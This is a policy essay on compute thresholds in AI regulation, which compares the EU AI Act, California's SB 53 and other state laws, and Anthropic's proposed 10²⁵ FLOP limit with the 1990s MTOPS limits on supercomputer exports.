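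In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October, but the two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

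Open-weight models match closed ones after about half a year. The number of capable attackers can then jump even if no developer releases a better closed model, so a threshold for closed models protects people only for a limited time. The lag alone can't be used to estimate the slope of harm against capability, because open-weight models could be six months or six years behind in an ability that makes no difference to attackers.

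### Capability without equal units

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that capability has no scale, contrary to what all of this assumes. A thermometer has equal units, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. Points on a test are not equal units in this way. Someone who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better.

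The more elaborate measures have the same problem. Distances on Epoch AI's capability index depend on the curve it assumes between ability and the chance of a correct answer, and a different curve would fit about as well. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes of human work, but equal differences in minutes need not be equal differences in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the advance was 1.3.

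Squaring every capability score in the constructed model tests the objection. Models with 10, 20 and 30 points now have 100, 400 and 900, and the threshold moves from 20 to 400. The same models are still above it. A rule that says "add safeguards to any model at least as capable as this one" therefore still works however the scale is stretched, provided the models are ranked correctly.

The rule for setting a trigger below an uncertain threshold also holds when the scale is stretched, because it depends only on the probability that the true threshold is below the trigger. Stretching the scale moves the trigger and the threshold together, so that probability doesn't change.

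A model's distance from the threshold changes with the scale. A 10-point model is halfway to the threshold on the first scale and a quarter of the way on the second. Claims that a model has a safe margin, that capability is accelerating, or that one more point always raises harm by the same percentage therefore depend on which scale is used. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's old buffer, because effective compute has real units, but the buffer still depended on a reliable forecast of what extra compute would do.

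Even the order of models on a general index can be wrong for the purpose, because a model that is excellent at programming can rank above one that is more useful for biology. Lewis recommends arguing about specific outcomes in their own units wherever possible, and thresholds can be set this way. The share of beginners who complete a laboratory task, the hours an expert needs and the cost of a working exploit all have a true zero and equal units.

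A regulator could then set the threshold at the point where beginners with a model succeed three times as often as beginners with the tools of 2023. Measuring this difference would be expensive but feasible. If the baseline were the 6.6 percent success rate of the 2025 trial, researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a threefold increase, and about 320 in each for the same chance of detecting a doubling.

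## Computing limits in law, from supercomputers to AI models

Trials with hundreds of participants take months, so lawmakers have mostly based their AI limits on computing, which is easier to measure. The United States had already tried a computing limit on supercomputer exports in the 1990s. Officials raised that limit five times in 30 months and later switched to a different measure.

### Export limits on supercomputers

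The US government worried that other countries would use fast American computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines, so it required exporters to get a licence to sell computers above a certain speed. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a computer's specifications instead of timing the computer on real work. If the processors shared one memory, the formula counted the first in full and each further one at 75 percent. A computer with eight such processors, each rated at 4,000 MTOPS, scored 4,000 + 7 × 3,000, or 25,000 MTOPS.

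In 1994 the government raised the speed at which it classed a machine as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. In October 1995 President Clinton announced a new system that sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy computers of any speed, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. Most of the argument was about a group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which sales to this group needed a licence.

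| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials gave much the same reason each time: computers at the old limit were on sale around the world or soon would be. The 1995 limits drew on the study *Building on the Basics* (1995), in which Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control and expected that level to reach about 7,000 by 1997. By 1999 Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4 desktop as fast enough to fall under the export rules. In January 2001 the Clinton administration also argued that controls on computer hardware were losing their effect, partly because buyers could link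 small machines together.

Goodman and his co-authors had explained that such a limit makes sense only if it is above the speed of computers too common to control and below the speed that a dangerous use requires. If common computers become fast enough for the dangerous use, no limit can work. The official reasons for raising the limit all concerned the speed of common computers. The government raised it because it could no longer enforce the old one. Weapons designers did not need faster computers in 2002 than in 1995, so the danger threshold had not risen.

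Congress had required the president to justify each increase by reporting on the availability of the computers, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the president's 2001 and 2002 reports did not adequately cover military uses or the effect on national security. It published this finding in August 2002 in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High-Performance Computer Controls*.

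### Clusters of ordinary machines

The GAO had already raised a more basic problem in December 2000, in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. Buyers could connect many ordinary computers into a cluster and get the performance of a much larger machine. The GAO concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid basis for controlling computing power.

The eight-processor machine described above scored 25,000 MTOPS, over the February 2000 limit for civilian buyers in China. But a machine with four of the same processors scored 13,000 MTOPS, well under the limit. A buyer could order two of those without a licence and connect them with a network cable. The speed of the largest machine a country imported was therefore a poor measure of how much computing the country could do.

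Raising the limit could not fix this, but the old measure was still somewhat useful after clusters appeared. A cluster handles calculations well when they divide easily into separate parts, but a single large machine kept its advantage on calculations whose parts must constantly exchange results.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which multiplies a machine's speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors, the specialised kind found in custom-built supercomputers, and by 0.3 if it uses ordinary ones. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a machine with vector processors reached at about 0.8 trillion actual operations per second and a machine with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The new measure therefore gave more weight to the machines that were hardest to replicate with a cluster.

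Officials replaced the measure more than five years after the GAO's finding. They also had to raise the new limit several times over the following decade, so the change did not end the need to update the number.

### The AI limits and what they require

The table compares the main AI laws, which set limits in total operations rather than speed. President Trump revoked the first, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025.

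| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Main duties above the limit | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | The Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
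| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, but with incident reports due within 72 hours | The legislature |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, plus independent audits | The legislature |

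The three states' thresholds for who is covered are materially identical, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's original rules also covered distilled models and set a minimum training cost of $100 million. The state dropped both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

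The EU's limit is more flexible than the American ones. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below the limit because of the model's capabilities. Under the state laws, a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP is outside the definition, however capable it is.

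California's legislators had earlier considered covering capable models that use less compute. The first draft of SB 1047 applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations and to models of "similar general capability". ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called the second condition largely unintelligible because the draft did not define its terms. The criticism was fair, since a developer could not have known before training whether its model would qualify. But the clause would have covered capable models that SB 53 misses because they were trained with less compute.

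A later draft of SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At first, the two conditions described much the same models. But *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, cites a projection that the cost of a training run of this size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The cost condition would therefore soon have exempted models that the compute condition was meant to cover. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

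Laws also differ in what they count as training compute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The EU's explanatory text also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model trained on another model's outputs can therefore have a higher total in the EU than in California.

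### How quickly the limits can change

In 2025, the legal research institute LawAI commented on the draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. It warned that a compute threshold can cover too much and too little at the same time. The threshold may include models that regulators have since learned are harmless, while missing smaller training runs that better methods have made more capable. LawAI concluded that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete, so laws should make updating it quick and easy.

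California chose a slow method for updating its law. An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

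Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and public comments closed on 1 June 2026. If the legislature acts on the report in 2027, a new limit would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would fall nearly sixfold over those 19 months.

The criteria for the review favour compute. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will be covered, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties. None of these criteria covers how well the limit separates dangerous models from harmless ones, although the department must also review recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

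Other governments have tried faster methods. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a Trump administration order that set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency. The figure can then change quickly, but developers find it harder to plan. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would instead limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI developers use for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

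### Why some want a higher limit and others a lower one

When the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP as its threshold in 2023, few models were near it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to a change. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules in August.

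Raising the limit would address the complaint that too many models now pass it. In the United States, however, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 proposed a lower one because capable models can now be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The proposed federal limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure (Anthropic, 2026).

Developers use more compute to train their largest models each year, and they also get more capability from each operation. A limit meant to mark the frontier, the most advanced models at the time, therefore has to rise with the largest training runs, while a limit meant to mark danger has to fall as dangerous capabilities take less compute to reach.

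Suppose a frontier limit and a danger limit both start at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls to a third each year, then after two years the frontier limit should be 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP and the danger limit about 1.1×10²⁴. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ by a factor of 225, and a compromise between them would serve neither purpose.

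The laws mix the two purposes. The EU's rules concern systemic risk, but they define the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The stated concern of California's law is catastrophic risk, but its review must keep the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), favour sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but state that their models might need further legislation later.

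A frontier limit is practical because new dangers usually appear first in the most advanced models, and a regulator with few staff can examine only a few models properly. But older models do not become safe when better ones appear. If a 10²⁵ FLOP model could help someone make a weapon in 2024, a model with the same ability can still do so in 2026 unless defences have improved, and more people may have access to it.

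The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore measures how much work the limit creates, not whether the models are dangerous. If tests showed that models just above the limit add little risk, governments could raise it on the grounds that it was set too low. They could also raise it because they decide they cannot supervise so many models, as American officials decided they could not control so many computers. That may be a good reason, but they should give it openly instead of presenting the change as a new estimate of where danger begins.

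The two groups are also considering different numbers of models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, the American states may soon face the same complaint as Europe, while their limits still miss some of the most capable models.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses, 凤凰网 reports. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some took much less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

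This is useful evidence because developers usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish said that disclosing them was a competitive disadvantage. But he did not give a figure for each model, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare the models' compute with their capability. He also could not say how much compute other developers use. EconoTimes associates leading models with about 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure and McCandlish's disclosure can both be true if developers differ greatly in efficiency, which would make compute a poor way to compare their models.

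The disclosure also weakens one argument for compute limits, that outsiders can verify training compute by checking how many chips a developer used and for how long. According to McCandlish, outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute. Public counts of models above a limit depend partly on such estimates, so some may include models that fall below it. A regulator with access to a developer's records could estimate compute more accurately.

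McCandlish blamed the 10²⁶ limit for leaving the 2026 Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports only that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, so the definition of a reportable incident may also be responsible. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom later asked officials to consider widening that definition. A lower compute limit brings more models under a law but doesn't change which events their developers must report.

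According to McCandlish, a limit of 10²⁵ would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This makes the proposal look less self-serving, but the claim depends on Anthropic's own comparison with rivals whose figures it does not know.

### Revenue conditions and smaller developers

On 30 November 2026, David Sacks objected to a 10²⁵ limit. According to EconoTimes, he argued that it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers whose systems are less capable than the leading ones. Large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and safety tests, so the rules might give them an advantage over competitors.

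Anthropic's proposal addresses much of this by covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under the state laws, any developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has some duties, but most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The EU's compute limit has no revenue condition.

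The table applies these rules to four invented developers. None of them spends $1 billion a year on research.

| Training compute | Yearly revenue, all from AI | EU | California | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| 3×10²⁵ FLOP | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Covered |
| 3×10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |
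| 5×10²⁴ FLOP | $2 billion | Not presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Not covered |

Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a 10²⁵ limit alone than against Anthropic's version. Some indirect costs would remain. A large developer may pass its testing costs on to small companies that build products on its models, and a company just above the revenue limit would carry a heavier burden than its largest rivals.

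Revenue conditions make it more likely that a covered company can afford to comply, but they can also leave dangerous models uncovered, because low revenue does not make a developer's model less dangerous. A small company could release a capable open-weight model without being covered by Anthropic's proposal. The proposal relies on dangerous models being expensive to develop, and efficiency gains steadily weaken that assumption. A spending condition helps cover well-funded companies that have not yet earned much, but it does not cover a cheap model from a small company.

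Separate rules for different duties would reduce this problem. A small developer could report a few basic facts about a capable model without paying for a full audit. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for minimum standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If California adopts them, the compute limit will matter less.

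### Is compute the wrong measure?

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute limits will probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed out that small newer models often outperform much larger old ones, and that developers can make a model more capable without much more training compute. She argued that governments should not write a fixed number into law because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Executive Order 14110 supports part of her case. It set a limit a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences, which makes sense only if the same amount of compute can carry more risk in some kinds of model than in others.

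In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute limits, but only as a first filter that developers can apply easily before training. They accept that compute is only a rough measure of risk, so they argue that a model above the limit should get a closer evaluation, including capability tests, and that the results should determine what precautions it needs.

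Hooker disagrees with Heim and Koessler less than it first seems. Hooker's evidence shows that compute is a bad basis for deciding which models are dangerous and which are safe. Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a filter to select models for a closer look. Their defence depends on how many dangerous models the filter misses, because nobody examines those further.

Suppose developers release 40 large models in a year, five of them dangerous. A limit of 10²⁶ operations selects ten models for assessment, including two of the dangerous ones. A limit of 10²⁵ selects 30, including all five. If each assessment costs $2 million, the lower limit costs $40 million more and finds three more dangerous models, at about $13 million each. That is cheap if such a model could do serious harm. The lower limit would be poor value if every selected model also needed $100 million of safeguards, whatever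 its assessment found.

A first filter should therefore have a low limit and light duties. The EU's limit is lower than the states', and the Commission can add models below it or exempt models above it, but the duties above the limit are fairly heavy. The states impose lighter duties on most developers, but their limit is higher and they have no way to include a capable model that falls below it. McCandlish's disclosure is a serious problem for the states' approach because several of the models their limit misses were among the most advanced of the year.

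Hooker's remedies have weaknesses too. She suggested a limit that adjusts automatically, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the models with the most compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, and legislators wouldn't have to change the figure. But it is a frontier limit, so it would rise even if smaller models became more dangerous. She also suggested combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. That could rank models better, but someone would have to choose the weights, and developers would find it harder to predict whether the law covers them.

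### Moved or mistaken?

The case for lowering the 10²⁶ threshold passes most of the tests for whether a threshold has moved, because efficiency gains would push it down and are large enough to matter. Its main weakness is that there are few independent estimates of those gains.

Raising the EU's limit is not justified as an estimate of danger. Better methods would lower the danger threshold, so they are no reason to raise the limit. Stronger defences could justify a higher limit, but a regulator would have to measure them. The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for raising it, as it is for any rare event.

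Compute does less well on the test of a second episode, which is that a moved threshold should work again, at least for a while, once someone corrects it. Some capable models also fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of operations needed for training is roughly six times the number of active parameters (adjustable values the model uses at each step) times the number of pieces of text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10²⁵. A limit of 10²⁵ would have covered Meta's model but not DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most of the tests it used to compare the two.

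Lowering the limit tenfold also helps only briefly. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 allows more capability than 10²⁶ did in October 2023. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this: it calls for a review at least once a year and states that a capability threshold may make sense later.

Compute thus shares a weakness with the supercomputer limit, because it works best for comparing models made by similar methods. MTOPS could rank two machines of the same design, but failed once buyers could get the same performance another way. AI regulators could find out how serious this weakness has become by requiring developers to report each model's training compute and test results confidentially. A lower compute limit would be worth keeping if differences in compute explained most of the differences in capability across companies. If companies' methods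 explained most of them instead, each new limit would soon miss capable models again.
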